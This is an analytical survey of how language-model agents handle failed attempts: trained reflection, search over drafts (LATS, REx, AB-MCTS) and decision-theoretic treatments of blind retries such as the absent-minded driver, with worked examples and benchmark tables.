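*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and the models often recovered within the same output. But a model may notice an inserted error more easily than its own, since it probably would not have made the inserted one.

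*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that the stronger model's errors are harder to fix. Survivor selection could produce the same pattern if the problems the stronger model still gets wrong are the harder ones.

Recent models do much of their checking before they give a first answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) points out that testing such a model measures what a further revision adds to that checking. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (2026) argues that the effect varies by task, and that gains with outside feedback do not show that models can recognize their own mistakes. The original finding is still a useful warning about what an experiment proves, but it is less reliable as a general claim about what models can do.

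### Training models to write useful reflections

Even if untrained models diagnose their failures badly, developers may be able to train them to improve. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks with automatic checks. In the first, the models chose and filled in a software function call. In the second, Countdown, they combined three or four numbers into an equation with a given result.

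When a model failed, the scaffold reported the failure and prompted the model to explain briefly what had gone wrong. The model then tried again with its explanation in the context. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded only the words of the explanation, not those of either attempt. The training used GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

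| Model and task | Untrained, first attempt | Untrained, after reflection | Trained, first attempt | Trained, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B, function calls | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

When both models had a second attempt at function calls, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% and an untrained model ten times its size scored 76.6%. Bensal and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged other abilities. Most scores on four general benchmarks changed by less than a point, although Qwen-2.5-7B lost about two points on each of two mathematics benchmarks.

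Much of the improvement appears in the first attempt, before the model has written any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the training improved reasoning in general. If so, the results support the training method but are weaker evidence for reflective retries.

The main missing control is a blind second attempt. After training, the small Countdown model solved 34.9% of puzzles on its first attempt, and reflection recovered about 15% of the failures. Given that success rate, a blind retry might have recovered as many, but without the control, we can't tell.

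Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems over several turns, showing it only its earlier answers and a message to try again. The reward fell with each extra turn, and the model lost points for repeating an answer. This training raised the success rate over several turns by up to 14% compared with a model trained on single answers and sampled independently in parallel. A failure notice without a diagnosis can therefore be useful, at least after training that discourages repetition.

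### Training across linked attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt separately, so a failed attempt receives no reward even if it uncovers something useful. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called LaMer in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* that gives earlier attempts part of the reward for a later success. The agent has up to three attempts at a task and writes a reflection after each failure. The default discount is 0.6 per attempt, so if the third attempt succeeds, the second receives 60% of the reward and the first receives 36%, ignoring a further discount within each attempt.

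They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with the same model trained on independent attempts, with the same number of attempts per training step. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and WebShop. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one and three attempts, with the strongest of the ordinary training methods as the baseline.

| Task | Ordinary training, one attempt | Ordinary training, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
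|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

The ordinary agent gained at most about three points from two more attempts, because training had made its attempts similar. LaMer gained between 13 and 30 points. LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt at Minesweeper and WebShop, which is consistent with using early attempts to explore. The ordinary agent is therefore the better choice on those two tasks for a developer who can run only one attempt.

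Training made the difference here. Without it, the same model did slightly worse with Reflexion than with a plain prompt, solving 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts compared with 12.9%. *R³L* (2026), which also trains agents to reflect and retry, found that retries brought almost no gain at the start of training in most of its settings. Averaged over all of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's retries beat the first attempt 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld but only 36.5% on WebShop.

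These results favour reflective retries, but the baseline had not been trained for several attempts. A blind policy trained for coverage would be a stronger baseline. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because linked attempts have to run in sequence.

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent carried from one attempt to the next. The agent solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles and 80.5% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts when it carried only short reflections, compared with 34.8% and 69.5% when it carried only full transcripts. Giving it both was no better than giving it reflections alone.

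### Moving the lesson into the model

Training can also remove the need to show a deployed agent its failures. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, receive feedback, write a reflection and try again. They rewarded both attempts and the reflection, then trained the model to produce the successful second attempts from the original prompt alone. The trained agent works without reflections, and any retry it makes can be blind.

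Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by showing it its failed attempts. With roughly equal training compute, this raised its final reward on Sokoban from 0.06 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.87, and on HotpotQA from 0.45 to 0.56. They withheld the rules of Sokoban, so a failed attempt contained information that the agent could not get from the prompt, which probably explains why the gain was so much larger there.

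A version that replaced the reflection with the raw first attempt and a general instruction to improve earned a reward of 0.59 on Sokoban, still far above ordinary training. But on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, the same version scored 0.60, below the 0.86 of ordinary training. Keeping reflections for use on other tasks usually helped, but it slightly hurt a weaker model on Sokoban, perhaps because false lessons stayed in memory.

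A lesson that helps on a different task must be more than a reminder of one failed answer. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to read a batch of attempts and write general instructions for a second model. The reward was the second model's average score when it retried the tasks in that batch with the instructions. The second model was then tested on new tasks, with one attempt at each. On ALFWorld and the grid game MiniHack, the trained model's instructions led to higher scores than an untrained model's on most types of task not seen in training. This is better evidence of useful diagnosis than success on a repeated task, although the comparison was with an untrained model's instructions rather than with extra attempts.

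Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained a model only on its own written accounts of its attempts. The accounts drew on the agent's actions and the available test feedback, but the training neither rewarded those actions nor taught the model to copy them. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO reached 48.0% with twice as many updates. The smaller number of updates is the stronger result, since the lead over GRPO is six tasks out of 500.

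They also trained the model on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After training, it solved a task from the mathematics library SymPy 1.75% of the time and one from the SymbiFlow project 3.29% of the time. Light and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn from failures alone. However, an agent with a 1.75% success rate from the start would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the SymPy result is weak evidence that the model could not solve the task before training.

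## The case for search that chooses between starting afresh and building on a failure

Supporters of search argue that a scaffold should decide after each result whether to draw a new attempt or extend an old one, rather than follow a policy fixed in advance. A scaffold that always restarts will discard even a draft that passes nine tests out of ten, while always building on the last failure can use up the whole budget on a draft based on the wrong idea.

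The results of Olausson and colleagues already gave some support to this approach. Repair helped GPT-4 when it wrote many drafts and repaired each one once, but hurt when it wrote a few drafts and repaired each one many times. However, the researchers set the numbers of drafts and repairs beforehand, and the best split may vary from task to task.

Search methods arrange attempts in a tree. The root is the original context, each node below it is a draft or a partial attempt, and a node's children are its possible continuations. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) point out that both fixed policies are special cases of this search. Blind retries give the root many children and never extend them, while a chain of refinements extends a single branch.

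### Sampled and proposed children

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied search to reasoning problems by splitting a solution into short steps. At each step, the model writes several candidates and rates them, and the scaffold extends only the best. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 - 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 - 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

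The scaffold can get the candidates in two ways. It can sample them independently by calling the model several times with the same context, which amounts to a blind retry of a single step. Yao and colleagues did this for a writing task, where each step was a plan or a whole passage and two samples would rarely be the same. The scaffold can also ask for a list of different next steps in one output, so that the model sees the items it has already written and can avoid repeating them. Yao and colleagues used lists for the Game of 24 and for crosswords, where a step is only an equation or a word.

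Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing one particular equation. Five independent samples will contain 3.5 copies of it on average, and 17% of the time all five will be the same. Asking for a list avoids the copies, but the model writes the whole list in one output, so if it misreads the puzzle at the start, every item may share the misreading.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. The model rated each candidate step's chance of leading to 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the scaffold kept the best five at each stage.

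| Design | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt with written reasoning | 4% |
| One answer with up to ten refinements, told when it was wrong | 27% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts with written reasoning | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The full search cost $0.74 per game, and the 100 attempts cost $0.47. For $0.74, a blind policy could have made about 160 attempts, which would probably not have closed the 25-point gap. Early rating helped because about 60% of the ordinary attempts went wrong in their first equation.

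The game suits search unusually well because it has only three steps and simple arithmetic often shows that a position is hopeless. On the writing task, tree search did no better than having the model revise a single draft up to five times. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the tree-search passages at 7.56 out of 10 and the revised drafts at 7.67. Revising the tree-search passages raised their score to 7.91.

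### Tree search for agents that act

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended search to agents that use tools and receive results from an environment. Each node in their design, LATS, holds the task, the actions so far and what the agent observed after each one. The scaffold uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, and repeats six operations until it succeeds or runs out of budget:

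1. **Selection.** The scaffold starts at the root and follows the child with the highest selection score until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** The model samples several possible actions there, usually five, and the environment returns a result for each.
3. **Evaluation.** The scaffold gives each new node a value, λ·LM + (1-λ)·SC. LM is the model's own rating of the attempt so far, SC is higher for actions that the model samples repeatedly, and λ sets the balance.
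4. **Simulation.** The scaffold keeps extending the most highly valued node until the attempt ends.
5. **Backpropagation.** It uses the final reward to update the value of every node on the path.
6. **Reflection.** After a failure, the model writes a lesson, as in Reflexion, and later iterations include it in their context.

The selection score of a node s with parent p is

UCT(s) = V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s))

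V(s) is the node's current value, N is the number of visits, and w controls how much the scaffold favours nodes it has rarely visited. Zhou and colleagues mostly used w = 1.

Suppose the scaffold has visited a node nine times and gone on to child A seven times and child B twice. A has a value of 0.6 and B has 0.4. A scores 0.6 + √(ln 9 / 7) = 1.16 and B scores 0.4 + √(ln 9 / 2) = 1.45, so the scaffold tries B, even though A has the higher value. If that attempt fails with a reward of 0, B's value falls to (0.4 × 2 + 0) / 3 = 0.27. The scores are now 1.17 for A and 1.14 for B, so the scaffold returns to A.

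The SC part of the value rises when the model repeats an answer, even when that answer is a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues used 100 HotpotQA questions to compare LATS with repeated attempts by ReAct, a basic agent loop that alternates reasoning and actions. All the agents used GPT-3.5. LATS made up to 50 attempts per question and sampled five actions at each expansion.

| Design | Correct answers |
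|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 50 attempts | 38% |
| ReAct, best of 250 attempts | 42% |
| Reflexion | 51% |
| LATS without lessons | 58% |
| LATS | 63% |

This is stronger evidence against blind retries than the HumanEval results, because LATS still scored 21 points higher when ordinary prompting was given 250 attempts. Most of the gain came from the search, since removing the lessons lowered the score by only five points. However, the result again depended on an answer key, and LATS used about 173,000 tokens on each question it solved.

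The gain was smaller on WebShop, the simulated store. With up to 30 attempts at each of 50 shopping instructions, LATS bought a fully matching product 38% of the time, compared with 35% for Reflexion and 32% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. Its lead over Reflexion amounts to one or two purchases. The lead was larger when partial matches counted, with LATS averaging 75.9 out of 100 against Reflexion's 64.2. For programming, Zhou and colleagues reported that LATS with GPT-4 scored 92.7% on HumanEval, but plain retries matched or beat LATS when Kapoor and colleagues reran it.

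### Refining or restarting as a bandit problem

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. A gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against learning more about the others. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats code repair as a bandit problem. In its method, REx, each program written so far is a machine, and playing it means asking the model to fix that program, usually with one of its failing tests in the prompt. If the fix fails, the new program becomes another machine.

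The list also includes an empty program. "Fixing" it means writing a program from scratch, so a restart competes directly with every possible repair.

For each program, the scaffold keeps a Beta distribution, which describes its uncertainty about the chance that the next fix will succeed. A distribution Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). If a program passes a share h of the tests and N attempts to fix it have failed, its distribution is

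Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1-h) + N)

The setting C determines how much weight the test results get. The empty program has no test results, so its distribution is Beta(1, 1 + N). The scaffold draws one random number from each distribution and asks the model to fix the program with the highest number. This rule, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the program that looks best but sometimes picks another.

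Take C = 20, a setting that worked well on the harder benchmarks, and suppose the model has written one draft. One attempt from scratch has therefore failed, and the empty program has Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33. The chance of a restart depends on the draft:

| Draft | Failed fixes | Distribution | Mean | Chance of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 8 of 10 tests | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 6% |
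| Passes 8 of 10 tests | 10 | Beta(17, 15) | 0.53 | 23% |
| Passes 2 of 10 tests | 0 | Beta(5, 17) | 0.23 | 60% |

The second row leaves out the ten programs that the failed fixes produced, which would also be candidates for the next call. The scaffold will probably repair the good draft and restart after the bad one, and it becomes less likely to choose a good draft as more attempts to repair it fail. The means don't have to be accurate success rates, because the scaffold only uses the distributions to compare programs.

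Tang and colleagues tested REx with GPT-4, allowing at most 300 model calls per problem, or 64 on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. They compared it with always fixing the program that passed the most tests, expanding the tree level by level, and writing a fixed number of drafts and then refining them in turn. REx needed about half as many calls on competition-level APPS problems and a fifth to a half as many on a software verification task. It reduced calls by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 on ARC but did not reduce them on introductory APPS problems.

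With the full budget, REx solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives. On the two easier levels of APPS, the policy of always fixing the best program ranked first. All three alternatives also refine programs, so REx's savings over them do not measure how many calls it would save over blind retries.

The better argument for REx is that it needs less tuning. Writing a fixed number of drafts worked almost as well on competition-level APPS and ARC, but it was the worst policy on the verification task, and the best number of drafts changed with the benchmark. A developer who already knows the right number for a set of tasks gains little from REx, but most developers don't know it before they run the agent.

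### Deciding whether to go wider or deeper

Misaki and colleagues apply the same kind of choice at every node of a tree. Their method, AB-MCTS, can always give a node another child, whereas the standard tree search they compared it with adds five children at each expansion. A new child of the root is a blind retry. Below the root, the model sees the earlier drafts on that branch and their feedback. After each new draft, the scaffold updates its estimates for the drafts that led to it, so a later success can raise the estimate for an early draft. In REx, by contrast, a program's distribution depends only on its own test results and the number of failed attempts to fix it.

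It is hard to predict the score of a child that does not exist yet. One version of AB-MCTS estimates it from how much the existing branches differ. Suppose refinements of the best branch reliably score 0.6, while the scores of fresh answers are normally distributed around 0.5. If the standard deviation of those scores is 0.3, the scaffold's random draw for a fresh answer will exceed 0.6 about 37% of the time, compared with about 16% if it is 0.1. The scaffold therefore restarts more often when the scores of fresh answers vary widely.

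On CodeContests, the scaffold scored drafts with public tests, and hidden tests decided the result. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls per problem, every version of AB-MCTS beat both blind sampling and standard tree search at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, the methods performed about equally until the budget passed 64 calls. In one of three machine-learning competitions, a version of AB-MCTS finished slightly behind blind sampling.

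Neurohive's *TreeQuest Framework*, a summary of a wider set of tests, reports that AB-MCTS scored 40.6% on CodeContests with 128 calls, compared with 37.9% for blind sampling. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, AB-MCTS scored 39.1% and blind sampling 37.8%. These gains are small for so many calls, and a scaffold limited to four attempts would have little evidence about which branch is better.

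### Who makes the choice in newer agents

Some coding agents already include tree search. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 agents and found full Monte Carlo tree search in Moatless Tools. DARS-Agent uses depth-first search, which follows one branch down before trying another. AIDE, an agent design that *SpecBench* (2026) tested on long coding tasks, extends the highest-scoring program by drafting, debugging or improving. AIDE shows the model only the path that led to that program, whereas LATS passes lessons from one branch to another.

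Newer methods use more information to decide what to extend. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) introduces CodeTriage, which learns from the content of a proposed edit whether it is worth extending. REx and AB-MCTS rely on scores and counts, so they treat a sensible edit and a pointless one the same if both pass the same tests. BG-MCTS takes the remaining budget into account. With one call left, extending a nearly finished draft may be the only sensible choice, while with 100 left the scaffold has room to try something new.

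Other designs let a model choose. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the main agent decides which parts of a task involve trial and error and opens a separate branch for each. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a coordinating model can tell other agents to look for radical ideas or to make small refinements. The coordinator may pass on what earlier branches found, but it is instructed not to tell an agent which idea to pursue.

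The scaffold may not need a search algorithm. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model approximates Thompson sampling when it sees its earlier programs and their test results. The model's training data contain many software histories in which failed attempts precede a working fix, so it may learn to choose programs in proportion to their chance of being right. If so, an ordinary reflective loop already balances new ideas against repairs.

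The evidence for this is indirect. The model's programs stayed varied over several rounds while gradually converging. Liu and colleagues' results count against it, at least for some models, because their model often repeated an answer already known to be wrong, which Thompson sampling would never do. I would not rely on the model to choose between starting afresh and building on a failure unless a test on the actual task showed that it tried something different after failures.

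Developers can also use search only during training. *TGPR* (2025) uses Thompson sampling to build trees of code repairs and trains a model on the results. The trained model then works without search.

### Tasks that cannot go back

Critics object that tree search has to return to earlier states, which many real tasks do not allow. Zhou and colleagues answer that a scaffold can often do this by copying the earlier text back into the context. That is enough for a reasoning problem, but an agent's actions also change its workspace. If the scaffold restores the text but not the files, the context will describe code that no longer exists.

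A coding agent's scaffold can save a copy of the workspace at each node, but restoring that copy does not undo a sent email or a purchase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some environments do not let an agent return to earlier states, and that their benchmarks were simple compared with real environments.

The objection is weaker against methods that search over complete attempts. REx stores finished programs and needs no saved state from halfway through an attempt. An agent could do the same with patches, applying each one to a clean copy of the project. The scaffold would then have to restore only the starting state, which a blind retry also requires. However, the agent would repeat its exploration of the project unless the scaffold passed on some of what the agent had found earlier.

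Returning to a saved state can still help if the scaffold saved the right one, as it did on one task in the Terminal-Bench experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. But the scaffold needs a way to recognize such a state.

Some designs are meant to make going back unnecessary. *PAUSE* (2026) adds a planning call before a coding agent's first edit to the source code and keeps the existing conversation and files. This may prevent a bad first edit, but the agent has no second branch to try if the plan is wrong.

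### Good branches abandoned by mistake

Search also depends on the ratings that guide it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's rating from LATS, its score on HotpotQA fell from 63% to 37%, slightly below the best of 50 blind retries.

A wrong rating can be worse than none on a particular task, because the scaffold may drop the only branch that leads to a solution. In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiments, the scaffold abandoned a partly filled grid if GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible. But GPT-4 did not recognize some rare words, and took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", so it sometimes called words impossible in grids that were already correct.

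The search solved 4 of 20 crosswords with this rule and filled in 60% of words correctly. Without the rule, it filled in 41.5% of words correctly and submitted only one correct grid, although it reached a correct grid in 4 puzzles, including 3 that the search with the rule failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. Abandoning branches therefore helped on average, but it kept the search from solving some puzzles that it could otherwise have solved.

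The risk of rejecting a good branch grows with the length of the task. Suppose only one branch leads to a solution, and at each step the model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The branch survives three steps 73% of the time but 20 steps only 12% of the time. Results from the Game of 24 may therefore not carry over to long coding tasks.

Supporters of search reply that the ratings only have to be good enough. In Yao and colleagues' tests on the Game of 24, good proposals mattered more than good ratings. When GPT-4 both proposed and rated the steps, the success rate was 74%. It fell to 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 took over the rating, and to 31% when GPT-3.5 took over the proposing instead.

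REx reduces the danger by giving every program some chance of being chosen again, even one that fails every test, though it may not be chosen again within 300 calls. REx also rates programs by running tests, which is usually more reliable than asking a model. But the share of tests passed can mislead. A program built on the wrong algorithm may pass eight easy tests out of ten, while a nearly correct one fails all ten because of a missing import. With C = 20, REx would strongly favour the first program, and would regularly choose the second only after many failed attempts to fix the first.

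## The best policy when attempts cannot be told apart

Reflection and search both need some record of earlier attempts. A blind retry has none, but the agent can still vary its answers at random. Decision theorists have studied such problems since the 1950s, and their results show how much a well-chosen random policy can achieve and how much memory could add.

### Information sets and the retry loop

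*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a decision problem as a tree. The decision-maker acts at the nodes, and each path from the root is a possible course of events. An information set is a group of nodes that the decision-maker cannot tell apart, so a policy must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, at every node in the set.

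A decision-maker with perfect recall remembers every information set it has passed through and every action it has taken. Formally, all the nodes in an information set share the same record of both. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a footballer who picks a side for a penalty before the whistle and picks again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The footballer has imperfect recall but still knows which of the two decisions this is. Under absentmindedness, one path passes through the same information set more than once, so the decision-maker does not know whether it has already chosen.

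In a blind retry loop, the agent cannot tell its third attempt from its first, because both start from the same context. A longer context window makes no difference, since the scaffold starts each attempt with only the original prompt. Within an attempt, the agent has perfect recall as long as its commands and their outputs stay in the context.

The theory also applies when no one forgets anything. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organization that gives simple instructions to many agents acting at different times. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to AI. When people run many copies of the same agent and no copy knows what another has seen, it can be useful to treat all the copies as one forgetful agent. Parallel blind attempts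 therefore pose the same problem as blind attempts in sequence.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the decision-maker has no external device for keeping track. A scaffold could easily provide one by writing the attempt number into the prompt, so absentmindedness in a retry loop is a design choice.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a driver in a bar, planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver will not remember whether he has already passed one.

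No fixed policy gets him home, because he would have to continue at one exit and turn off at the other. Always turning off is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. If he instead continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1-p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

4p(1-p) + p² = 4p - 3p²

A fair coin gives 1.25. The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3.

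The driver must make a new random choice at each exit. If he tosses one coin in the bar and follows the result at every exit, he always turns off or always continues, so his average payoff cannot exceed 1. A retry loop has the same weakness if it reuses one random seed, because each attempt then tends to repeat the same draws.

Randomizing can beat every fixed policy only under absentmindedness, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Isbell. If each path visits an information set at most once, the payoff of a mixture there is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so the best single action does at least as well. When a path can return to the information set, an action's probability can be multiplied by itself, which produces the p² in the driver's formula. In any absentminded problem, some set of payoffs makes mixing strictly better. For example, the only outcome with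 a positive payoff could require two different actions at the same information set.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result for agents that maximize the chance of succeeding at least once, as a retry loop does. A random policy is never the only best one if the agent may use any policy, including one with full memory, but it can be if the agent is limited to memoryless policies. Their example of the memoryless case is based on the driver.

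### Why the driver wants to change the plan

The driver's plan seems to become a mistake once he is on the road. Suppose first that he cannot randomize. In the bar, the best plan is to continue, for a payoff of 1. At an intersection, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either exit, so turning off appears to be worth 2, even though he knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences have not changed. But if he would also have turned off at the first exit, he must be there now, so he should continue, and the same reasoning starts again.

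The conflict remains if he can randomize. If he continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection, then over 900 trips he can expect to turn off at the first exit 300 times, get home 200 times and reach the motel 400 times, for an average payoff of 4/3. He passes through the first intersection 900 times and the second 600 times, so whenever he is at an intersection, he should think it 60% likely that it is the first.

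With those odds, continuing with probability 1/3 appears to be the best policy for the rest of the trip, with an expected payoff of 1.8 compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who reasons this way will change his policy at the first intersection of every trip. He will then turn off there on 600 of the 900 trips, get home on 200 and reach the motel on 100, so his average payoff falls to 1.

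The apparent gain comes from inconsistent assumptions. The odds are 60 to 40 only if the driver followed the old plan at the first intersection, but by the same reasoning he would already have abandoned it there.

Turning off with probability 5/9 is the only policy the driver would keep after this kind of reconsideration. Its expected payoff, as calculated in the bar, is about 1.19, less than that of tossing a fair coin at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

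### Beliefs and decision theories that endorse the plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but there is no paradox. They argued that a driver at one intersection controls only his action there, so he should take his behaviour at the other as given, while recognizing that the same reasoning applies at both.

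Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Turning off now has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit, where he then has a one-third chance of getting home and a two-thirds chance of ending up at the motel. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second exit, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to change the plan. The companion paper *The Forgetful Passenger* restates the conclusion that the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

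Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, objected that this reply also makes a strange assumption. If the driver will face identical circumstances later, changing his mind now seems to be evidence that he will change it then too.

Both sides are partly right about language models. Once the model's probabilities are fixed, the random draw on one attempt does not affect the draw on the next. But changing those probabilities, for example by adding an instruction to the prompt, affects every blind attempt.

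Philosophers describe this disagreement with two decision theories. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, so it treats a deviation at one intersection as a single event. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action indicates about other choices, so it treats the deviation as happening at every indistinguishable intersection.

Applying either theory also requires a view about where the decision-maker is likely to be. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 because they count awakenings, while halvers give it 1/2 because they count coin tosses.

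Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at each awakening that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she always accepts, she loses 45 cents on average, because she loses $1 twice on tails. A halver who considers each bet separately accepts and loses money. A halver who assumes that she will make the same choice at both tails awakenings counts the full $2 loss and refuses. A thirder who considers each bet separately also refuses, because she assigns heads a lower probability to account for the two tails awakenings.

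Tewolde and colleagues use general versions of both beliefs, which Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced. Applied to the driver, the four combinations recommend the following policies:

| Decision theory | Belief | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 67% | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Halving | 67% | 1.33 |
| Causal | Halving | 74% | 1.32 |
| Evidential | Thirding | 53% | 1.28 |

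An agent that uses causal theory with thirding accounts for the second intersection in its beliefs, while one that uses evidential theory with halving accounts for it in the effect of its action. Causal theory with halving leaves the second intersection out, and evidential theory with thirding counts it twice. Tewolde and colleagues credit Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), among others, with helping to establish how each belief should be combined with a decision theory. They credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with the general result that the best plan is stable under both successful pairings.

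The converse does not hold, because a stable policy can be bad. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe a highway with three exits, where only turning off at the third gives a payoff, which is 6. A driver who always turns off gets nothing. By causal reasoning he has no reason to change, since continuing once would take him to the second exit, where he would turn off. By evidential reasoning he would do better to toss a coin at each exit, which gives an average payoff of 0.75.

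A developer can design a retry loop without settling this dispute. The developer chooses the prompt, temperature and number of attempts in advance, as the driver does in the bar, and can compare whole policies by their average results.

### Three candidate fixes and two attempts

Suppose a bug has three plausible fixes and exactly one works. Given the evidence in the prompt, fix A is 60% likely to be right, fix B 30% and fix C 10%. The agent has two blind attempts, can write any fix without error, and has a verifier that identifies the right one.

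If the agent always tries A, it succeeds 60% of the time. The second attempt adds nothing, because it repeats a fix that has just failed. An agent that remembers its failure tries A and then B, and succeeds 90% of the time.

A blind agent can choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c on each attempt. If A is right, the agent fails only by missing it twice, which happens with probability (1-a)². The overall chance of success is

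0.6[1-(1-a)²] + 0.3[1-(1-b)²] + 0.1[1-(1-c)²]

At the best mixture, a small increase in the probability of A must raise the chance of success as much as the same increase for B, which requires 0.6(1-a) = 0.3(1-b). If the agent never tries C, this gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. Shifting a little probability from A or B to C would lower the chance of success, so the agent should leave C out. The chance of success is 0.6 × 8/9 + 0.3 × 5/9 = 70%.

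The mixture therefore recovers 10 of the 30 points that memory would add, but it lowers the first attempt's success rate to 50%. A developer who can make only one attempt should use A every time.

The best mixture changes with the number of attempts:

| Maximum attempts | Always A | Best blind probabilities for A, B, C | Best blind mixture succeeds | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% | 60% |
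| 2 | 60% | 67%, 33%, 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 59%, 41%, 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 51%, 38%, 11% | 86% | 100% |

The agent does not need to calculate these probabilities exactly. If it picks each fix with a probability equal to the chance that the fix is right, it succeeds within two attempts 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than with the best mixture.

An agent that knew it was in such a loop could also justify the two-attempt mixture from its own perspective. Under causal decision theory with thirding, trying either A or B now leads to eventual success 60% of the time, compared with 47% for C, so the agent has no reason to deviate from the mixture.

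An agent can reach the 90% result without full memory. If it sees only the attempt number, it can try A on attempt one and B on attempt two, provided it ranks the fixes the same way each time. Gilboa's reply to Piccione and Rubinstein shows a similar gain in the driver's problem. He treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first exit. If one always turns off and the other always continues, the average payoff is 2. But this requires the two agents to follow different policies, which is impossible for the driver because the two decision points look identical.

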